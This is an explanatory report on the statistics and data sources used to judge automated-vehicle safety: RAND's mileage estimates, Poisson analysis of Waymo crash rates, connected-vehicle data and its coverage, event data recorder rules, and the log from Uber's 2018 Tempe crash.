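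A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries before release. They recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, a paper posted in 2020, cites an earlier Poisson estimate by Smith that 99 percent confidence requires 725,000 miles without a crash, or 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

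Waymo's fleet would have passed RAND's first distance, 275 million miles, in early July 2026. It had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June. It had 170 million at the end of 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), so it was adding about 17 million a month. Most of those miles came from a taxi service already open to the public, so RAND's point still holds that a developer cannot collect them before release.

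The 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths, but Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that in January 2025 an SUV ran at high speed into cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, landed in the path of another car and died. Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused either crash, but both count because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

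Each death during the test increases the number of miles required. The multiplier in the rule of three rises from 3 with no deaths to 4.7 with one and 6.3 with two. At the 2025 death rate, a test with two deaths would require about 570 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a Bayesian analysis to calculate how many more death-free miles would restore support for a safety claim after a death, given a stated prior confidence that the vehicle meets an engineering goal.

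### Large and small improvements

Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect than the 20 percent improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example. Suppose human drivers would have had 10 crashes on average over a fleet's mileage. An equally safe fleet would have 8 or fewer about a third of the time, so a count of 8 is weak evidence of improvement. It would have 2 or fewer only about once in 360 times, so a count of 2 over the same mileage is strong evidence.

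The table below gives the miles needed to detect improvements of different sizes, using exact Poisson probabilities and RAND's standards of 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power. The benchmark for deaths is the 2025 national rate, and the other benchmarks are Waymo's.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | No events at all | 80% lower | 50% lower | 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.7 million | 5 million | 37 million |
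| Airbag deployment, any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 4 million | 12 million | 88 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 30 million | 93 million | 670 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million | 570 million | 1.8 billion | 13 billion |

The exact method gives about 13 billion miles where RAND found 11 billion. RAND's formula uses a normal approximation, which suits large counts. For an 80 percent reduction, the formula would give a shorter distance than the rule of three does, which cannot be right.

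Waymo has now driven enough miles that chance no longer explains the gap between its fleet and the human benchmarks for injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments, for which the company reports reductions of 82 to 95 percent. It does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a significant result. About three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles at the national rate for human drivers, and a fleet no safer than average would have two or fewer about four times in ten. Counts are also too small to settle the comparison for some narrower categories, such as head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, of which Waymo had 9 against an expected 13.

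Small counts of severe crashes can lead to alarming claims as easily as reassuring ones. A 2026 report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, one incident made up a third of the statistical case. If that means the report counted three crashes, the exact 95 percent interval for the expected count runs from 0.6 to 8.8. The true ratio could then be anything from about 0.3 to 4.4, even if the human drivers' rate were known exactly.

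### An interval from 34 crashes

At an earlier stage of its record, Waymo's fleet had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle over 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The human benchmark was 1.649 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 117 such crashes over the same distance. The fleet's rate was 71 percent lower.

The exact Poisson method finds the range of true rates that fit a count of 34:

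- The upper limit is the rate at which a fleet would have 34 or fewer crashes only 2.5 percent of the time. That happens when the expected count is 47.5, or 0.67 per million miles.
- The lower limit is the rate at which it would have 34 or more only 2.5 percent of the time. The expected count is then 23.5, or 0.33 per million miles.

The whole interval lies well below 1.649. Taking the benchmark as exact, the reduction is somewhere between about 59 and 80 percent.

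The human rate is also an estimate, but its random error is tiny because human drivers cover so many more miles. When an analyst divides one rate by another, the squared relative error is roughly 1/34 + 1/H, where H is the number of human crashes. Adding human miles shrinks only the second term:

| Human miles | Human crashes (H) | 1/34 + 1/H | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
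| 10 million | 16 | 0.090 | 48% to 84% |
| 100 million | 165 | 0.035 | 58% to 80% |
| 1 billion | 1,649 | 0.030 | 59% to 79% |
| 17.8 billion (the actual sample) | 29,352 | 0.029 | 59% to 79% |

Once the human sample exceeds about 100 million miles, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the fleet's 34 crashes. That threshold is specific to this example and rises as the fleet's crash count grows, but this makes little practical difference because the human samples cover billions of miles.

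These intervals account only for chance. If police records miss a third of injury crashes, or the human-driven miles come from quieter streets, a larger sample narrows the interval but does not remove the error. Kalra and Paddock also noted that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that beats one year's benchmark may not beat a later one.

### What more miles cannot fix

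Software updates can break the Poisson model's assumption of a constant rate, a concern that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.29 airbag crashes per million, and a new release doubles the rate over the next 10 million. The fleet would then have about 78 crashes in 260 million miles, which raises the pooled rate only to 0.30. Looking at the new release alone helps only a little. It would have about 6 crashes where the old software would have had 3, but the old software would have 6 or more about 7 percent of the time by chance.

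Waymo says it pools miles from all its releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power and because the fleet has grown so fast that recent miles dominate the total. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, since more than half of the 271 million miles were driven after September 2025. Waymo also notes that studies of automatic emergency braking pool several manufacturers. But those studies estimate a technology's average effect, whereas a regulator deciding whether a fleet may keep operating needs to know how safe the current version is. Waymo relies on separate pre-release tests to assess that.

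A running average that favours recent months, like the one Fraade-Blanar and colleagues proposed, is a compromise. With a weight of 0.6 on the latest month and equal mileage each month, it is about as precise as 2.3 months of data, or 39 million miles at Waymo's recent pace. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 63 airbag crashes and 8 crashes with a serious injury or death, enough to detect a large reduction in either, but they would average fewer than 0.5 deaths.

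Shared software also weakens the assumption that crashes are independent, because it can make many vehicles fail at once, whereas human drivers do not all fail at the same moment. In early April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have resulted. When one fault can cause a cluster of crashes, a Poisson interval is too narrow, and a long record without such a fault may be little help in predicting how bad the first one would be.

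Each new city has different streets and a different benchmark, so evidence there starts close to zero. Waymo reported statistically significant reductions in airbag and injury crashes after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 30 percent chance of having none. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a police-reportable crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers overall but 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

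The same applies to new types of road. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, but its published comparison still excludes freeways because it has too few miles there. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. This came after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 and, in a separate incident, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not appear in a crash count. The restrictions will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

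## What do connected vehicles transmit, and how well do they represent traffic?

Crash counts take millions of miles to become informative, but a connected vehicle produces data on every trip. Some vehicles broadcast their position and motion to everything nearby by short-range radio, so that other vehicles can warn their drivers of a possible collision. Many more send data over the mobile phone network to the carmaker, which may pass it to companies that sell it. Few cars on ordinary roads broadcast, so most of what researchers have learned about everyday traffic from connected vehicles comes from the commercial data.

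### Basic safety messages

A vehicle with a short-range radio sends a basic safety message about ten times a second. SAE's standard J2735 sets the format, and every message contains the same core fields:

| Core field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity and time | A temporary number, a message counter and the time in milliseconds |
| Position | Latitude, longitude and elevation, with an estimate of their accuracy |
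| Speed | Speed in steps of 0.02 metres per second, and the gear |
| Heading | Direction of travel, and the angle of the steering wheel |
| Acceleration | Lengthwise, sideways and vertical acceleration, and how fast the vehicle is turning |
| Brake status | Which wheels are braking, and the state of antilock brakes, traction control and stability control |
| Size | Length and width |

A vehicle can add optional fields to its messages, including a set of event flags. One flag indicates braking harder than 0.4 g, a rate that slows a car by nearly 9 mph every second. Others indicate that the antilock brakes have activated, that the wipers or lights have changed, that an airbag has deployed, or that the vehicle is about to cross a stop line without stopping. The receiving vehicle projects both paths forward and warns its driver if they meet, which it can do even when the other car is hidden behind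 a building or a truck.

The message contains no number plate or vehicle identification number, and its temporary number changes every few minutes to make it harder to follow a car across a city. Without a permanent identifier, researchers also cannot add up a vehicle's mileage or match its messages to a police report. A broadcast is lost unless a receiver within a few hundred metres stores it, so the archives cover only places with recording equipment and vehicles that kept their own logs.

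### Field trials and the change of radio

The archived federal primer *Free ITS Technical Assistance* cites research by the Volpe Center, a government transport laboratory, which found that communication between vehicles and with the roadside could address 81 percent of crashes involving unimpaired drivers. That figure covers the types of crash in which a warning could help. Warnings would prevent fewer, because some drivers would ignore them or react too late.

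The Safety Pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first large test of connected vehicles. Starting in August 2012, the University of Michigan ran about 2,800 cars, trucks and buses with radios and stored their messages. Most of the radios only transmitted. Equipment from different manufacturers could exchange messages in real traffic, although some warnings were false. NHTSA drew on the results when it proposed in 2017 to require such radios in new cars. It withdrew the proposal in 2023, so US carmakers are not required to install them.

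Three federal pilots followed, each with a different kind of traffic:

- New York City fitted about 3,000 vehicles, mainly from city fleets. The vehicles logged their data around each warning, but the city blurred the times and places to protect drivers, which made it hard to link a warning to a crash record. Tall buildings also disturbed the satellite positions on which the warnings depended.
- Wyoming equipped snowploughs, patrol cars and trucks on Interstate 80, where wind and snow cause pile-ups. It struggled to sign up private truck fleets.
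- Tampa recruited about 1,000 volunteers' cars, along with buses and streetcars, and tested warnings about wrong-way driving on an expressway with reversible lanes.

None of the pilots had enough equipped vehicles to show a change in the number of crashes. A warning between two vehicles needs a radio in both. If 4 percent of vehicles have radios and mix evenly with the rest, both vehicles have one in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 percent, of encounters. Raising the share to 20 percent would cover 4 percent of encounters. A later Ohio project reported 8 percent fewer crashes and 5 percent fewer near misses, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Survey Results from the Connected Vehicle Deployment in Ohio Revealed Safety Enhancements* (2024), but those figures come from a survey, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison of crash records.

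The radios are also changing. The Michigan trial and the three pilots used Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept the spectrum from 5.895 to 5.925 gigahertz for transport, and in 2024 it set rules for moving that band to cellular vehicle-to-everything radio (C-V2X), which is based on mobile phone technology (FCC, 2024). DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot exchange messages with each other. Remaining DSRC roadside units may operate until 14 December 2026 (FCC, 2025).

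Deployment of the replacement is still small. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, the national plan of August 2024, includes a target of having five uses of the technology operating in the transport band in all 50 states. Two years later, three federally funded sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah were still proving that their systems worked. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes demonstrations in Texas in July and Utah in August 2026, with Arizona's due later that year. Cars with factory-installed radios and cars with add-on units took part. The Arizona site aims to connect 750 physical and virtual roadside units to about 400 transit, emergency and freight vehicles, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.

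Li, Mathew and colleagues at Purdue University had already doubted that agencies could maintain such networks. In *Connected vehicle corridor deployment and performance measures for assessment* (2019), they concluded that a commercial cellular link was the most scalable choice for most applications. A cellular link is too slow for some collision warnings, but it provides useful data from a single vehicle even if no other vehicle nearby is connected.

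### Waypoints and event records

A commercial data set usually has two parts, waypoints and event records. Waypoints are the individual readings that make up trajectory data. Event records mark a change or an unusual movement, such as hard braking, a seat belt being fastened, or the wipers starting. Much of the published research used data from Wejo, a British company that collected both kinds of data from carmakers and collapsed in 2023. Other commercial data remained available after that. USDOT's *Utilizing Connected Vehicle Data to Identify Impacts of Congestion on Adjacent Agencies* (2026) describes a study of queues at Indiana's state borders that used connected vehicle data up to June 2025.

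Passenger vehicles in Indiana logged 11.3 billion waypoints and 279 million event records in January 2022, according to Hunter's Purdue thesis, *An Assessment of Connected Vehicle Data*. That is about one event for every 40 waypoints, or one every two minutes if the waypoints were three seconds apart, so most events must have been routine. *National mobility analysis for all interstate routes in the United States* (Desai, Mathew and colleagues, 2022) used about 470 billion records from all 50 states for August 2022.

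Zhang, Sadek and Qiao (2025) used 73 days of Wejo waypoint data from the Buffalo area of New York, collected in 2022 and 2023, in *Quantile—Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions*. Each vehicle reported every 1 to 5 seconds, and a typical day had about 40 million rows (6.7 gigabytes). The rows below use the main fields they list, with invented values for a car that slows down sharply.

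| dataPointId | journeyId | capturedTimestamp | latitude | longitude | ignitionStatus | speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-001 | j-51 | 2022-10-05 08:14:03 −04:00 | 42.931204 | −78.763915 | MID_JOURNEY | 88 |
| p-002 | j-51 | 2022-10-05 08:14:06 −04:00 | 42.931860 | −78.763921 | MID_JOURNEY | 87 |
| p-003 | j-51 | 2022-10-05 08:14:09 −04:00 | 42.932419 | −78.763930 | MID_JOURNEY | 62 |

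Between the last two rows the car lost 25 km/h in three seconds, an average deceleration of about 0.24 g. The driver may have braked much harder for half a second, but the waypoints are too far apart to show it. The car's own sensors take readings many times a second, so the car can detect such braking and send a separate event record.

The journey number lasts from one ignition to the next, so a trip with a stop for petrol is recorded as two journeys. *Assessing Connected Vehicle Data Coverage on New Jersey Roadways* (Dimitrijevic, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reports 8.17 billion points from 22.18 million journeys in June 2021, or about 370 per journey. Researchers can follow a car through a junction or along a motorway, but they cannot tell whether the same driver was there the day before, how old the driver is, or whether the car later crashed.

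Phones supply similar waypoints through navigation and other apps. Combining phones with built-in trackers can raise the share of traffic covered, and one combined product from the traffic data company INRIX reportedly covers 10 percent of US vehicle trips. Phone data are less consistent because the devices differ and a phone in low-power mode may report its position less often. Phones also don't collect data from the car's brakes, wipers or seat belts.

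### Measuring the share of traffic

The share of passing vehicles that appears in a data set is its penetration rate. Analysts measure it at roadside counters, which register every vehicle. Hunter, Mathew and Cox, with two co-authors, describe the method in *Estimation of Connected Vehicle Penetration Rate on Indiana Roadways* (2021), which compared trajectories with loop detectors at 24 stations. They proceeded as follows:

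1. Draw a zone a quarter of a mile long around the counter for each direction of travel.
2. Count the different journeys with waypoints inside the zone in each hour.
3. Divide by the number of vehicles that the loop detector counted in that hour.
4. For a whole day, add up both sets of counts before dividing.

Calculating the percentage from the day's totals keeps quiet hours from distorting the result. On the outer loop of Interstate 465 around Indianapolis, one Wednesday in January 2020, the connected-vehicle data included 3,382 of 42,467 vehicles, or 8.0 percent. Averaging the 24 hourly percentages would have given 8.8 percent.

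The study covered a Wednesday and a Saturday in each of three months of 2020, at 13 stations on interstates and 11 on other main roads. The connected vehicles in the data made up an average of 4.3 percent of traffic on the interstates and 5.0 percent on the other roads. One of the co-authors worked for Wejo, which supplied the trajectories, although the traffic counts used for comparison came from the state.

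The hourly figures on I-465 seem to vary wildly, from 2.6 percent at 1 a.m. to 31.8 percent at 6 a.m. Much of this may be an error in timing. The morning peak comes at 7 a.m. in the vehicle data but at 9 a.m. in the counter's data. Moving the counts two hours earlier makes the share much steadier:

| Hour starting | Connected vehicles | Loop count | Share as published | Share if the counts move two hours earlier |
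|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 13 | 491 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 6 a.m. | 209 | 658 | 31.8% | 7.8% |
| 9 a.m. | 158 | 3,167 | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| 5 p.m. | 352 | 3,690 | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| 7 p.m. | 128 | 3,185 | 4.0% | 8.1% |

From 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., connected cars' share of traffic would then range from 6.5 to 11 percent instead of 4 to 32 percent, and the daily average would hardly change. Whatever the cause, a large hourly swing at one station is poor evidence that connected cars make up a third of the traffic at dawn.

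Hunter's thesis applied the comparison more widely, to 381 stations in 11 states, with 1.7 billion counted vehicles and 70 million connected vehicle records. The New Jersey study used 46 stations that weigh vehicles as they pass. Zhang and colleagues give a coverage figure for Buffalo but do not check it against counters.

| Source | Place and period | Stations | Share of vehicles in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
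| Hunter and colleagues | Indiana, three months of 2020 | 24 | 4.3% on interstates, 5.0% on other main roads |
| Hunter | 11 states, August 2020 and August 2021 | 381 | 3.8%, then 3.9% |
| Dimitrijevic and colleagues | New Jersey, April to June 2021 | 46 | 2.6% on interstates, 2.3% on other expressways, 3.3% on other principal arterials, 4.4% on minor arterials |
| Zhang and colleagues | Buffalo, 2022 and 2023 | None | About 5–10%, as stated |

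Wejo estimated that it received data from one in 20 US vehicles. Most measured shares are lower, so the Buffalo figure may be too high for some roads, although the fleet had one or two more years to grow.

### Which vehicles, places and hours the data miss

A 4 percent share is enough for many purposes if connected vehicles are a fair sample. On a road with 70,000 vehicles a day, it provides data from 2,800 vehicles. In the New Jersey counts, the number of connected vehicles explained 95 percent of the hourly variation in total traffic on interstates, but only 57 percent on minor arterials. This is partly because the minor arterials carried about 280 vehicles an hour, of which around a dozen were typically connected.

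Connected-vehicle data are even sparser at night. Dimitrijevic and colleagues excluded any hour with fewer than 50 vehicles, and they also excluded 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. when they measured the time gaps between connected vehicles. At nearly every interstate station, more than 80 percent of the daytime gaps were under a minute, but they warn that night data may be too sparse for firm conclusions. On a road with 50 vehicles an hour, a 4 percent sample is two vehicles an hour. Sparse night data matter for safety because a large share of traffic deaths happen after dark.

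Coverage also varies by make of car, because a data set contains only the brands whose makers sell or share their data. In the Indiana study, connected vehicles averaged more than 9 percent of traffic at one station on State Road 9, about twice the share on similar roads. A carmaker that contributed much of the data had a plant 30 miles away, close to the same road. In Hunter's larger study, the share at interstate stations in August 2021 ranged from 1.6 percent in Indiana to 10.0 percent in Wisconsin.

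Data from a single manufacturer are less representative of traffic. In *Connected Vehicle Data Validation*, Abouali, Barrette and colleagues examined 1.9 million cases of harsh braking, acceleration and cornering by Ford vehicles around Detroit in the first half of 2020. Ford has its headquarters there, and the region has relatively many connected Fords, so the same analysis elsewhere would have less data. The data covered a smaller share of traffic on collector roads, which link local streets to main roads. The study left out freeways because coverage was limited and harsh events were rarer there.

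Commercial vehicles are probably under-represented, which would lower connected vehicles' share of traffic on roads with many trucks. Suppose trucks make up 20 percent of traffic on interstates and 8 percent on other roads, and none of them are in the data. If 5.4 percent of the other vehicles are connected on both kinds of road, connected vehicles make up 4.3 percent of all traffic on interstates and 5.0 percent elsewhere, which matches the Indiana averages. Hunter and colleagues suggested this explanation but had not yet tested it.

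The sample also consists mainly of newer cars, since older ones lack the modem. Their owners may be richer or older than average, and the cars are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking. Adjusting for the penetration rate does not correct for these differences. If connected cars make up 4 percent of traffic on a street and exceed the limit on 5 percent of their passes, while other cars do so on 8 percent, the sample shows a speeding rate of 5 percent when the rate for all traffic is 7.9 percent. Indiana's loop detectors record speeds as well as counts, so on roads that have them, analysts could test for differences in behaviour directly by comparing the speeds of connected cars with those of all traffic at the same spot.

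### What the data add on roads with few crashes

Police crash records contain little information about most residential streets. In *Analyzing Residential Speeding Using Connected Vehicle Data*, Feng, Park and Mondschein (2026) examined 2022 crashes in Charlottesville, Virginia, and the surrounding county. Only 172 residential road segments, under 4 percent of the total, had any reported crash, and 140 of those had just one. Most residential streets also lacked a usable traffic count, and the *Highway Safety Manual* has no chapter on them.

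Feng and colleagues used 14 days of waypoints from April 2022, recorded three seconds apart. After removing segments with fewer than 100 points, they had data on 3,754 residential segments, about 20 times as many as had a crash that year. They classed a point as aggressive speeding if the car was more than 10 mph over the limit, and as reckless speeding if it was at least 20 mph over.

At least one point was aggressive on 38 percent of segments, and at least one was reckless on 20 percent. Speeding was concentrated on a few streets. More than a fifth of the points were aggressive on 2.7 percent of segments. A city with money for a few speed humps could use a list of these segments to decide where to put them before crashes happen there.

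The list needs checking first. OpenStreetMap, the public map that supplied the speed limits, had none for 97.2 percent of the segments, so the researchers assumed 25 mph for those. On the second-ranked street, cars averaged 43 mph with little variation, which suggests the actual limit may be higher or the map may list the wrong road type. Most of the top segments adjoin faster main roads. Feng and colleagues think drivers there fail to slow down in time, but satellite errors that place a car on the wrong road could produce the same pattern.

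Their summary also overstates the difference between day and night. It describes night-time speeding as 27 times more prevalent, but 27 is the ratio of the 1,243 segments where the rate of aggressive speeding was higher at night to the 46 where it was higher by day. A segment where the rate rises from 1 to 2 percent counts the same as one where it rises from 1 to 50 percent. The count supports the claim that speeding is more common at night on most of the segments where it happens, but does not show how much more common it is.

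Residential streets rarely have traffic counters, so nobody knows what share of their traffic these trajectories cover. The New Jersey stations were all on minor arterials or larger roads. The trajectories are therefore hardest to check where crash records have the largest gaps.

On freeways, connected vehicles can show how drivers respond to rain and snow, including on days without a crash. Zhang and colleagues combined the Buffalo trajectories with readings from a weather station and trained a model to predict the range of speeds in each ten-minute period. Its prediction of the median speed was within 5 mph in 96 percent of the test periods. But a typical speed is not necessarily a safe one, so they capped their recommended speed at the legal limit and at the speed from which a driver could stop within the visible distance. The braking part of that distance is:

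d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, μ is the grip of the road and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 55 mph, a car needs about 126 feet to brake to a stop when the grip is 0.8, but 337 feet when it is 0.3, as on snow. Reaction time adds to both distances. The only weather station was on a university campus, and conditions on a freeway several miles away may have been different.

### Human or automated driving

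Most of these records, like most police reports, do not show whether a person or a system was driving. The main fields of the Buffalo data include only one vehicle status, the ignition, and the core fields of the basic safety message do not include automation status. A car with Level 2 driver assistance switched on produces the same kind of trajectory as the same car under manual control, and nothing in the row distinguishes the two.

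Road agencies therefore have little idea how much automated driving takes place on their roads. The Virginia Department of Transportation had no way to estimate the number of connected or automated vehicles on its roads, according to VTRC (2024), the state's transport research council. Commercial trajectories can describe how traffic as a whole behaves, which is close to how human drivers behave because people still do most of the driving. Researchers cannot use them to compare a car's motion with the automation on and off unless the supplier adds a field that records whether it is on.

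## What does an automated vehicle record about itself?

An automated vehicle's log can show whether a person or the software was driving, which police forms and commercial trajectories usually don't show. It can also show what the software detected, what it planned to do and which parts had failed. The contents vary by developer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, describes one log in unusual detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The log came from a Volvo SUV that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while Uber's self-driving unit was testing it.

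### The layers of a log

The software works in stages, and each stage produces data that the vehicle can store.

| Layer | Typical record | Uber's test SUV |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Images, lidar points and radar returns, each with a time | One lidar, eight radars, 11 cameras and 12 ultrasonic sensors |
| Tracked objects | An object's position, speed, class and predicted path | Four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other" |
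| Planned path | Where the vehicle intends to go, and how fast | A mapped route, which the software adjusted to avoid objects |
| Commands and motion | Steering and braking requested, and the movement that followed | Speed and steering, with automated braking limited to 0.71 g |
| Component and software status | Mode, faults, alerts and software version | Each engagement, disengagement and alert to the operator |

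Raw data take up by far the most space. In *Advancing crash investigation with connected and automated vehicle data*, Khattak, King and colleagues (2023) simulated a vehicle whose lidar returned about 30,000 points 50 times a second, or 1.5 million points a second. A single camera at their modest settings of 480 by 720 pixels and 60 frames a second would produce about 62 megabytes a second before compression. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep raw data only for selected parts of a drive. But a list of tracked objects contains only what the software found, so an investigator who suspects that it missed something needs the raw data.

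To track an object, the software links successive detections and calculates its speed and heading. Uber's software then predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

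Comparing the layers helps investigators find where a failure began. If an object appears in the raw data but not among the tracked objects, detection failed. If the software tracked the object but predicted the wrong path for it, prediction failed. If the prediction was correct but the software did not command braking, that points to the planning software. If the software commanded braking but the vehicle did not slow, that points to the brakes.

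The status layer records sensor faults, degraded modes (driving with reduced abilities after a partial failure), and requests for human help, such as a call for the driver to take over or a driverless taxi's request for advice from a remote employee. It also records the vehicle's attempts to reach a safe state, for example by stopping at the roadside, when nobody can resolve a problem. In Tempe, 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash, Uber's system warned the operator that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later and switched the automation back on ten seconds after that.

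The system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. A fault record covers only failures that the software can detect, so a vehicle can completely misjudge a situation while its status data look normal.

### What the law has vehicles save

US law does not require cars to have an event data recorder (EDR), a device that saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, but Clamann, Khattak and Clark (2021), in *Advancing crash investigation with connected and automated vehicle data*, report that 99 percent of new vehicles have one. The federal rule, 49 CFR Part 563, sets the minimum data a recorder must save, including speed, throttle position, whether the brake was on, the driver's seat belt, airbag deployment and the change in speed during the impact. The rule excludes sound and video.

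Recorders that meet only the original standard, which applied to vehicles built from September 2012, save five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. Five seconds is often too short to capture what drivers did before they crashed at an intersection or ran off the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings for each item instead of about 10.

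NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the new rule, which carmakers were to follow from September 2027. It now applies to a quarter of each manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles built in the year from 1 September 2028, half of those built the next year and three quarters of those built the year after. All such vehicles must comply from 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers have until September 2032, and makers of altered vehicles or vehicles built in stages have until September 2033.

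Carmakers and their suppliers argued that longer recordings need more memory and more backup power, because the car has to finish saving the data even if a crash cuts its electricity. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needs little new software or memory, and that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set. NHTSA estimated that the delay would save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million.

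A longer recording does not help if a crash fails to trigger the recorder. A recorder has to save data when an airbag or similar device deploys, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. A pedestrian is too light to slow a car that much. If the Uber SUV weighed 2,400 kilograms and the woman and her bicycle 85 kilograms together, hitting them at 39 mph would have slowed the SUV by only about 1.3 mph. Clamann and colleagues warn that recorders do not reliably capture collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

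The required items also do not include whether automation was on. Even a record of its state at impact would not always be enough. In 62 of the 260 California reports of automated-vehicle crashes that Khattak and colleagues studied, the automation had been driving before a person took over. Drivers can also override a system without switching it off. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver who crashed into a house in Texas had overridden Tesla's Level 2 system by fully pressing the accelerator.

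United Nations Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways, has a separate recorder for this purpose, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). An EDR saves a short series of measurements around a crash, whereas a DSSAD adds a dated entry each time control changes or something goes wrong, with or without a crash. The original regulation, from 2020, requires an entry when:

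- the system switches on
- the system switches off, with the reason: the driver used the off control, or took over by steering, braking or accelerating
- the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason, such as a planned end to automated driving, an unexpected event, a failure, or a driver who is unresponsive, absent or unbelted
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
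- the EDR receives a trigger signal
- the vehicle detects a collision
- the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop because the driver has not taken over
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Later amendments allowed lane changes and added entries for them. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second and the software version. Several entries can share a timestamp, so the recorder must also preserve their order.

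China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it requires time-stamped entries when the automation switches on or off, or asks a person to take over. Unlike the UN regulation, it also requires a continuous recording around a collision or a serious risk of one, with data on the vehicle, the automation and the surroundings. An investigator could use that recording to study why a crash happened, as well as whether a person or the automation was driving.

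UN negotiators have also drafted global rules for automated driving systems in general. The drafts provide for a data recorder, a safety case, audits of the developer and monitoring after release. The negotiators wrote two parallel texts because countries such as the United States and China do not take part in the UN system of mutually recognised approvals. A working party approved both drafts in January 2026 and sent them to its parent body for a vote that June.

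In the United States, the equivalent is voluntary. SAE's recommended practice J3197, from 2020, lists data for Level 3 to 5 systems to log in a crash or near-crash. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has its own DSSAD standard, and its vehicle group asked NHTSA to write it into the EDR rule and to keep the 2027 date. But NHTSA adopted the delay as proposed.

### One crash on a police form and in a log

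A police form for the Tempe crash would have contained roughly these facts. At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a 2017 Volvo XC90 travelling north on Mill Avenue hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry, the street lights were on and the speed limit was 45 mph. The woman died (K on the injury scale), and the 44-year-old operator was unhurt (O). The SUV had minor front-end damage. An officer who knew about the test programme could have added that the automation was engaged. A reader would probably conclude that the woman had stepped out in the dark and left the car no time to stop.

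The vehicle's log gives a different account of the last six seconds, which NTSB reconstructed:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Object class | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the SUV's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
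| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the lane to the left | None for the object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
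| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
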